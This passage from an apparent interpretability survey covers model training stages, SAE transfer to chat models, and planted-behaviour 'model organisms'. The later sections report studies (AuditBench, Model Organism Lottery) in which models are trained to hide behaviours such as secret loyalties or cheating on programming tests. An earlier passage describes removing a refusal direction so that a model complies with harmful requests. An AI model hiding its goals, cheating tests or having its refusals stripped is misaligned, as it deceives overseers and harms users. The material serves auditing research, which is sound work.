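Attention uses four square matrices per layer. The query and key matrices produce the vectors whose match sets the attention weights, and the other two are the value and output matrices. An MLP expands the stream to 3,072 dimensions, four times its width, and shrinks it again. The smaller terms are biases, constants that the model adds after each multiplication. The matrix that turns the final stream into logits has no separate row because GPT-2 reuses its token vectors for this.

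Without the token and position vectors, 85,056,000 weights remain, two thirds of them in the MLPs. The indirect object identification circuit consists only of attention heads, which contain the other third.

OpenAI first gave GPT-2 small's total as 117 million parameters, a miscount that many papers still repeat. Model names can also be misleading. Pythia 160M has exactly as many non-embedding parameters as GPT-2 small, but its total is about 162 million because it stores separate input and output embedding matrices. Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing models by their non-embedding parameter counts for most analyses.

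### What developers publish

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo Hybrid, the most recent general-purpose Olmo, in March 2026 (Ai2, 2026). It combines attention with recurrent layers, so Olmo 3 is the better model to compare with the other families here.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Training text public | Checkpoints from pretraining | Several seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Not stated | No | No | No |
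| Pythia | 300 billion | Yes | 154 per model | 10, up to 410M |
| Olmo 3 | About 6 trillion | Yes | Yes, from all three stages | No |
| Gemma 3 | 2 to 14 trillion, by size | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 | About 15 trillion | No | No | No |
| Qwen3 | About 36 trillion | No | No | No |

Public weights are enough for most of the methods described so far. Researchers can remove heads, trace circuits and train SAEs on any model in the table. This lets them learn what the finished network does, but they usually can't tell why training produced it.

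Without a model's training text, finding out why the model behaves as it does can take a lot of compute. People had found Llama 3 easy to extend to long texts, but Meta had not disclosed its training data, so nobody knew whether the data or the architecture was responsible. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 comparable models on identical data, using more than 170,000 GPU hours, and concluded that the architecture was the main cause.

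Pythia makes some questions of this kind much easier to study. Biderman and colleagues asked whether a passage is more likely to be memorised if it comes early or late in training, and found that the position makes no difference. They could answer this only because the order of Pythia's training data is known. They also restarted Pythia models from a late checkpoint and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the models' bias on a gender-bias benchmark. The experiment required the training text, the checkpoints and the training code.

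Biderman and colleagues also used the intermediate checkpoints to compare how often a term occurs in the training text with how well the model handles tasks that use it. A correlation emerged only after step 65,000, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. The final checkpoints alone would have shown the difference between large and small models, but not how late in training it arises. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks the order in which skills emerge across about 20 checkpoints each of OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project. The earlier *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

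*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, so that researchers could check whether a result was an accident of a single run. Each new run had different starting weights and a new shuffle of the training data. With 154 checkpoints per run, this added nearly 7,000 checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the extra runs to check whether its results about attention heads depended on a particular run.

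Training a current large model with extra seeds would be very expensive. Training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, at two dollars per processor-hour. Pretraining, including its two later stages, took 47 of the 56 days.

Fully open models keep appearing. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, 2.8 billion of them active for any token, and offers checkpoints from every major training stage, along with the data mixtures and code.

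#### When one name covers several checkpoints

Experiments can be hard to repeat even on a well-documented model. On March 31, 2023, EleutherAI replaced the first version of Pythia with a retrained suite that had more uniform settings, so papers from before that date may describe different weights from those now available under the same name. The models had also been renamed two months earlier, and the current Pythia 160M was once called 125M. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* excluded the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia from its results because that model's checkpoints may not match the published data order.

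GPT-2 causes a different confusion. OpenAI released only the final weights, but *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists results for GPT-2 small at steps from 0 to 400,000. Such checkpoints can only come from a retrained copy, and several exist. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs at two GPT-2 sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used GPT-2 models retrained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's unreleased data. Retrained copies have GPT-2's architecture but are different model instances, so the head numbers Wang and colleagues reported don't carry over to them.

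### Small models made from larger ones

Researchers often treat small models as miniature versions of large ones that learned in the same way. For several of the most popular small models this is wrong, because their developers used *distillation*. In distillation, a student model learns from the predictions of a larger teacher:

L = −(1/N) Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) log p_θ(v | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

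The inner sum runs over tokens v in the vocabulary, and q is the probability that the teacher assigns to each one. Ordinary pretraining is the special case in which q is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. If a text reads "She poured the tea", ordinary pretraining trains the model to predict "tea" after "She poured the", whereas a teacher might give 40% to "tea", 30% to "coffee" and a little to "concrete". The student learns from all these probabilities, so each token of text provides more information.

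Google used distillation to pretrain the 2-billion- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 and all sizes of Gemma 3. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B, then training the smaller models partly on the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Alibaba describes using distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models only during fine-tuning. GPT-2, Pythia and the Olmo base models learned to predict the actual next token throughout their training.

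Distillation affects comparisons between sizes. The eight sizes of Pythia differ in their dimensions and a few settings such as the learning rate, but they were trained on the same text in the same order. If a feature turns up in both the smallest and the largest Gemma 3, however, it may have come from a teacher model and not from a general tendency of networks to learn it. The same is true of a feature found in both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, because those models are closely related even before any fine-tuning.

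Removing weights from a model, or *pruning*, also changes what interpretability tools find, by an amount that depends on the method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's ready-made SAEs to pruned copies of Gemma and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in a model's activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. The FVU was 0.011 for the intact Gemma 3 1B. Removing half the weights with Wanda, a method that accounts for how active each weight's input is, raised it to 0.024. Removing the half with the smallest magnitudes raised it to 0.077 and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. The paper calls 0.024 barely above the baseline, which is fair in absolute terms, but it is more than double the original error. These copies received no training after pruning. Llama 3.2 did, so its features may have moved further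 from those of the original model.

### Fine-tuning

Developers usually begin fine-tuning with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the sum normally covers only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not to imitate users. Special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. These tokens may not have appeared in a base model's training data, which complicates any comparison of its activations with a chat model's.

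Fine-tuning need not change all the weights directly. In *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, the developer freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and the update has rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. LoRA saves memory and restricts the change in W to a few directions.

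#### Preference training

For many prompts it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, learns from such pairs:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

- x is a prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. E is the average over all such triples in the data.
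- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- π_ref is the same quantity in the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.
- Each log-ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer relative to the reference.
- β sets how strongly a given change in these ratios counts. Values around 0.1 are common.
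- σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With β at 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one drops further.

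The formula comes from an older method with two steps. Developers first trained a separate reward model r(x, y) to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjusted the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. The best possible solution to this second problem is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The chance that a person prefers one answer is modelled as σ of the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

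#### Reinforcement learning and distillation from answers

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and a person, another model or a program scores them. A basic form of the update follows the gradient

E[ (R − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where R is the score of answer y and b is a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. The update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. Ettinger and colleagues used such verifiable rewards as the last stage for both Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Each had first gone through demonstrations and DPO.

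They also made a third set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They did this because the leading open experiments of this type had started from models with undisclosed pretraining data. If that data contained the test questions, even a meaningless reward could appear to improve the model, because training would only bring out memorised answers.

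Distillation also works in fine-tuning, usually in a simpler form. The teacher generates answers, and the student trains on them as it would on human demonstrations. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies. DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its much larger R1. The demonstrations for Olmo 3 Think also include machine-written reasoning, so a model trained entirely on public data can still get some of its behavior from other models.

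Most developers of open models publish at most a base model and a finished chat model. Sometimes the base is missing, as with Qwen3 32B. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exceptions it used. OLMo 2 at four sizes and Olmo 3 7B have public checkpoints from after training on demonstrations, after DPO and after the final stage. So does Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1. Researchers can use these checkpoints to work out which stage changed a circuit.

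### Whether findings survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and mostly makes small changes to them. An attention head therefore keeps its position and often its function, so researchers can look for a circuit in the same place in the fine-tuned model, which they can't do in a copy retrained from scratch.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on a task with seven boxes. The model reads sentences such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must complete "Box F contains the". They studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, while Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without it.

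The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Some heads gather information about the sentence in which the queried box first appears. Others find the matching object's position in the text and carry that position to the end of the prompt. A last group, the value fetchers, uses the position to attend to "apple" and copy it. Much of the information the heads pass on is a position in the text rather than a word, as in GPT-2's indirect object identification circuit.

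They then ran only these heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced every other head's output with an average. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's.

| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

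Random sets with the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the circuit was clearly still present. In Goat and FLoat, the circuit did better than the whole of Llama-7B. Each group of heads also kept its role.

But the arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, use more than the original circuit. Fine-tuning raised Goat's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the original circuit accounts for only 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in both models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the original 72. The additional heads do the same kinds of work, so "enhanced" is a reasonable description of the mechanism, as the paper's title suggests. However, the base model's circuit omits more than half of the heads the fine-tuned models use.

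To find where the improvement arises, the researchers copied activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This shows that the two models still represent objects in compatible ways, which fine-tuning could easily have disrupted. But the value fetchers come last, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier heads, and the result doesn't show that the value fetchers alone improved. Prakash and colleagues say that one task and three fine-tuned models can't establish how typical the result is.

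#### Base-model SAEs in chat models

SAEs allow a broader comparison because each one covers many features at once. If an SAE trained on a base model still reconstructs the chat model's activations, the base model's features can still be used to describe the chat model. OpenAI relied on this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and then applying it to post-trained versions.

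Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested the practice in six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. In the base model, switching an SAE trained on that model from ordinary web text to chat conversations increased its FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the type of text rather than the change in weights. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on a quarter as much text.

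Qwen2.5 lost very little in any of these tests. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would have made the base model resemble a chat model. That seems likely, but nobody outside Alibaba can check, because the company hasn't released the data.

Transfer can also fail. SAEs trained on the base version of the first-generation Gemma 2B reconstruct the chat version's activations badly, apparently because fine-tuning changed that model's weights unusually much. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found a partial failure in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. At most depths, a base-model SAE disturbed the instruction-tuned model no more than an SAE trained on that model did. At the deepest layer tested, the base-model SAE disturbed it more, perhaps because fine-tuning most directly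 affects the layers closest to the output.

#### The same features in different use

Good reconstruction does not show that a feature still becomes active in the same situations. Galichin and colleagues gave base and chat models identical text and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens where the models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since their SAEs use 100 features at a time, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. They call this change *feature drift*, in which the dictionary still reconstructs the chat model's activations well but the chat model activates different features from it.

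Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma 2 2B as their case study. Earlier work had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild it from the features of a base-model SAE. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model, and took the top 64 from each list. Only five features were in both.

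The features chosen in the chat model worked much better. When the researchers removed the direction rebuilt from them, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true refusal direction. With the features chosen in the base model, it fell only to about 70%. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat model's features made the chat model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the one from the base model's features had almost no effect. Someone who studied harmful requests only in the base model would have found 64 plausible features, nearly all of them the wrong ones for explaining refusal.

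Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposes existing features instead of creating new ones. Their evidence for repurposing is stronger than their evidence that no new features are created. Even the better set of 64 features has a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it captures about a quarter of that direction by squared length. An SAE trained on the base model can't have a feature for something that exists only in the chat model, so anything new would be in the remaining three quarters.

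*Crosscoders* are designed to find such new features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, with a separate direction in each model for every entry. If an entry's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues cite crosscoder work that found such chat-only entries for apologies and tool use. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, warn that the usual training penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The number of new features found therefore depends partly on the method, since crosscoders tend to overcount them and base-model SAEs tend to undercount them.

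Reasoning training also builds on what the base model already contains. According to Galichin and colleagues, Ward and colleagues (2025) found that the base model has a direction for backtracking, which means abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another, and that reasoning training amplifies this direction. A base model can therefore contain components of a behaviour it rarely shows, and researchers can learn what those components are for only by comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one.

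## Models trained to have a known behaviour

Galichin and colleagues rebuilt Gemma's refusal direction from SAE features and could compare the result with a direction that earlier researchers had found. Most behaviours have no such reference. If a method suggests that a chat model secretly favours one company's products, nobody can say whether the method is right. With planted-behaviour models, researchers know the right answer because they trained the behaviour into the model. They give the model to a person or program that doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often an interpretability method leads to the right answer.

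### The usual recipe

Most builders fine-tune a finished chat model on one of two kinds of data. In *transcript distillation*, the model trains on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trains on machine-written texts, such as news articles or test reports, that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used both transcripts and documents to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a secret loyalty to one country. They had a version of Claude play PRISM-4 to produce the transcripts, and collected 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They also generated 40,000 documents about imaginary evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way. Training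 on these documents was enough to make Llama show the behaviour when its instructions said it was PRISM-4.

At first, the AuditBench models often described their planted behaviour when simply asked about it, which would make them useless as a test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them further to keep it hidden. Some were trained only on answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while others were also trained against answers that did. AuditBench has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two kinds of data and two kinds of further training.

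Training that concentrates on one subject like this is called *narrow fine-tuning*. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* that AI companies instead fine-tune their models on a diverse mixture of tasks. In narrow fine-tuning, the loss covers only a small part of what the model does, so the rest of its behaviour can change in strange ways without penalty.

### Traces on unrelated text

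Narrow fine-tuning also makes a planted behaviour easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours, built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six gave dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Another six played Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

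The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They then averaged the difference between the two residual streams at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = mean of [h_ft,j − h_orig,j]

Here h_ft,j is the fine-tuned model's stream at position j, halfway through the network, and h_orig,j is the original model's stream at the same place. Although the text was unrelated to the planted behaviours, δ reflected them. When the researchers converted δ into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at each model's best position were related to the fine-tuning data. For the cat model, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also tried *steering*, which means adding a scaled copy of δ to the stream while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat model produced a line about cat coffee.

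GPT-5 received these activation results and could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. It was less successful at identifying details, earning at least four points out of five for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them. Ordinary chat fine-tuning left little or no trace of this kind, so the traces seem to come from the narrowness of the data.

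Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's stream that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original:

h′ = P h_orig + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P keeps the component of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. The replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the constant signal had been useful there. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss for Qwen and Llama, so the signal had been harmful there. Gemma's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as when the same replacement was made along unrelated directions.

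If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents scored above two points on average. But all three models also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was mixed in, especially the Llama model. Some of the traces may therefore have faded because the planted belief was weaker.

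### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues dealt with this confusion in *The Model Organism Lottery* by comparing models that show the same behaviour about equally often. They trained two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, to show three harmless behaviours. The table gives the rates at which OLMo showed these behaviours on prompts about the relevant subject.

| Name | Planted behaviour | Original model | After training |
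| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CakeBake | Gives one of eight false facts about cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F | 3% | 23–31% |
| ItalianFood | Favours Italian dishes when the subject is food | 3% | 9–15% |
| MilitarySubmarine | Mentions submarines when the subject is military | 21% | 75–81% |

The paper calls six of the seven training methods *post-hoc* because they start from a finished chat model. They use transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

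The seventh method, *integrated DPO*, is new. The researchers went back to the OLMo checkpoint from before its original DPO stage and repeated that stage with slightly different data, altering or adding less than 2.5% of the about 378,000 preference pairs. The model therefore learns a behaviour such as mentioning submarines alongside everything else the stage teaches, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. The method imitates this less convincingly for Gemma, because Google hasn't released that model's fine-tuning data. The researchers instead added a DPO stage with OLMo's data on top of the finished chat model.

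Combining three behaviours, seven methods and two base models gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training to match the strength of the behaviour across models. On prompts kept aside for testing, nearly all the models in the main comparison came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The match is close for submarines but loose for Italian food, where the OLMo models range from 9.2% to 14.5%. The researchers also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts and that a language model could not guess it from ordinary answers. The OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents failed the second check, so the researchers left them and their Gemma counterparts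 out of the main results.

The researchers then distilled each behaviour into new models, training OLMo students on answers written by Gemma teachers and Gemma students on answers written by OLMo teachers. They used different base models for teacher and student because a student built on the same model as its teacher can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, as the cat model had from numbers. Each behaviour had eight teachers per base model, one from each training method and one that had only been told in its prompt how to behave. Each teacher taught two students, one of which also trained on extra answers to unrelated prompts, for 96 students in all.

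### Four ways to read the behaviour

Like Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues worked mainly from activation differences. They compared each model with a checkpoint from before the behaviour was planted, and interpreted the differences in four ways.

An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on conversations about activations, classification tasks, and predicting the text around an activation. They showed one of these oracles the activations of a model playing Taboo with the secret word "tree", and it named the aim of the game and the word.

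For the 61 models, Szablewski and colleagues gave the oracle activation differences from 20 unrelated prompts and asked it general questions about what the differences contained. A second language model, which wasn't told the planted behaviour, read the oracle's answers and guessed the behaviour. Judges that had been told the behaviour marked each guess right or wrong. The oracle's accuracy is the share of these verdicts that were "right".

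*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such scores can be misleading, because an oracle may reconstruct the text behind an activation and answer from that text. This is less of a worry here, since text about other subjects would not reveal the model's fondness for submarines.

In the second method, steering, a language model compares steered and unsteered answers and guesses the behaviour, and a judge rates the guess from 1 to 5. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output matrix to the activation difference to get token probabilities. The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for how representations change from layer to layer. For both lenses, a judge that knows the behaviour picks the relevant tokens from the top 100 and adds up their probabilities. This test is easier than the other two because nobody has to guess what the tokens have in common.

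### Results at equal strength

The training method made a large difference even when the models behaved almost identically, for example in the logit-lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns give the total probability of relevant tokens.

| Training method | Mentions submarines | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
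| Post-hoc DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

The model trained on unmixed transcripts is by far the most readable with the logit lens at the last layer, where it scores about twenty times as high as the integrated DPO model, but it is the least readable one layer earlier. Even a claim that one particular model is easy to read with the logit lens is therefore too broad unless it specifies the layer.

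The ranking of training methods by readability also changed with the behaviour and the reading method. Integrated DPO had the most consistent rank. With activation oracles and steering, it was essentially the least or second-least readable in every family and on both base models, although the logit lens result differed for ItalianFood. Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% for the integrated models and 41.1% for all directly trained models.

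#### Students of trained models

Distillation made the behaviours much harder to find. Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3% for students of trained teachers, well under half the figure for directly trained models on the same architectures. Accuracy varied widely with how the teacher was trained, from 28.9% for students of teachers trained on transcripts to 21.7% for synthetic documents and 5.6% for DPO.

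Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces of its own. A student never sees this data, only the teacher's ordinary answers with the behaviour mixed in. This explanation seems plausible, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't easily account for students of prompted teachers. These students also learned only from another model's answers, yet oracles read them much more successfully. The comparison is imperfect, because the prompted teachers mentioned the planted subject on as many as 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and some of their students revealed the behaviour in their ordinary answers.

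#### Mixed data

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons between OLMo models, it lowered oracle accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made almost no difference in four. For students, mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had trained on transcripts, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents.

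This result does not necessarily contradict that of Minder and colleagues, because the two experiments held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of fine-tuning documents and let the strength of the belief vary, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength about the same, which sometimes took much more training. The OLMo cake model was trained on 13,504 examples with mixed DPO data, half of them about cakes, compared with only 2,688 for the unmixed version. The additional cake examples could have restored some of the traces that dilution removed. The unrelated data was also less varied than intended, since about 36% of the dataset used for mixing with transcripts and DPO pairs were duplicates.

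#### Data, base models and references

The source of the training examples also affected how easy the models were to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues made most of the submarine data by rewriting answers from existing datasets. Models trained on entirely new examples mentioned submarines about as often but were harder to interpret with the logit lens and steering. The researchers don't know which property of the data caused the difference.

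Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between methods are probably not due to chance in a single run. But Szablewski and colleagues tried this only with the cake models, which were hard to read and whose scores had less room to vary than those of the submarine models.

The base model sometimes affected which training methods gave the most readable models. For ItalianFood, OLMo and Gemma produced similar rankings with oracles and steering, but for CakeBake the rankings differed substantially. Part of the difference could come from the oracles, because each base model needs its own and one oracle may be better than the other.

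Szablewski and colleagues also tried activation oracles and the logit lens without a reference model, and both generally did worse. The large differences in oracle scores between training methods disappeared, with every ItalianFood model scoring about the same. An outside auditor usually has no earlier checkpoint of a commercial model to use as a reference, and even the developer may not have one that differs only in the behaviour being investigated.

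Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worst of the four methods that Szablewski and colleagues list in a LessWrong post about the project, but the full paper reports them only in an appendix. On unrelated prompts, the share of relevant features exceeded the noise threshold of 5.7% in only one of the 12 Gemma models tested, where it was 6.2%. On military prompts, all five submarine models rose above the noise, but an auditor would already have to know to check military topics. The test used one ready-made SAE at a single layer, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

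### Larger models and more worrying behaviours

The Lottery's models have only about a billion weights, and the behaviours they were trained to have are harmless. A model that size is probably too small to deceive or deliberately underperform in the ways auditors worry about. The integrated method also changes only the DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect a behaviour learned earlier, such as in pretraining, to be harder to detect because it would be more entangled with everything else the model learned, but they haven't tested this.

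AuditBench fills two of these gaps, since its main models have 70 billion weights and its behaviours include opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if one of its ten final guesses was right. Even under this generous rule, the way the models were trained made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents and were then trained on answers that didn't reveal it, and 22.2% for models that learned it from transcripts and were also trained against revealing answers.

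Tools that examine a model's internals helped only with the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for transcript-trained models with the weaker form of secrecy training. For models with the stronger form, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, whichever data had been used to train the behaviour. The best tool overall used another language model to write many openings for the audited model to continue. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% without examining the audited model's internals.

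Both studies suggest that results on one kind of planted-behaviour model may not hold for another. AuditBench is weaker evidence that the training method is responsible, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match how strongly their models showed the behaviour. The document-trained models also revealed their behaviour more readily when questioned, even after secrecy training, which could partly explain why they were easier to audit. Document-trained models were easier than transcript-trained ones in AuditBench, but Szablewski and colleagues found that neither kind was consistently easier.

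AuditBench's results seem more favourable to SAEs, although SAEs added little when averaged over all behaviours. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, Claude found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without special tools, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. AuditBench's tools examine each model without the original for comparison, so its modest results for interpretability don't show how well these tools would do when the original is available, which is the setting where the Lottery's methods worked best.

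A score in AuditBench also depends on the investigator. In models trained to cheat on programming tests, an SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Claude, the investigator, then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the behaviour. Someone who saw only the final score might conclude that the SAE had produced no relevant features.

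### Choosing models for a benchmark

A high score on one planted-behaviour model shows that a method can find that behaviour when it is planted in that way in that base model. A low score is harder to interpret, because the same method might succeed if the behaviour had been planted by training on transcripts instead of by DPO.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a variety of behaviours and train each one into several base models by several methods. They want builders to ensure that the models being compared show the behaviour equally often, and to report the rate. They also recommend including integrated models where possible, and students of DPO-trained teachers. The students are easier to produce, since an integrated model takes about four hours on four H100 processors and needs the original fine-tuning data, while post-hoc training takes about half an hour on one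 A100, an older processor.

Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future system with a real hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues advise builders to mix in as much unrelated training data as they can without losing the planted behaviour. That may still be worth doing, but given the Lottery's results, builders can't assume it makes the test harder.

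A harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. Integrated training can reasonably be called realistic because it copies a real stage of development. The case for distilled students depends more on their difficulty, although many real models also train on other models' answers. The faint traces that Minder and colleagues found after ordinary chat fine-tuning suggest that the harder models are more realistic. Checking this directly would require a behaviour that researchers already understood and that arose without anyone planting it, such as refusal in chat models.

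## How architectural differences change what interpretability methods show

Szablewski and colleagues found that the most readable way of planting a behaviour sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma. The two base models differ in both architecture and training data, so the cause is still unknown. Architecture can change what a network learns, and it can also change what a method reports about networks that have learned the same thing.

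### How the default subjects differ

Developers have kept the outline of GPT-2 but altered nearly every part of it. The table compares six models.

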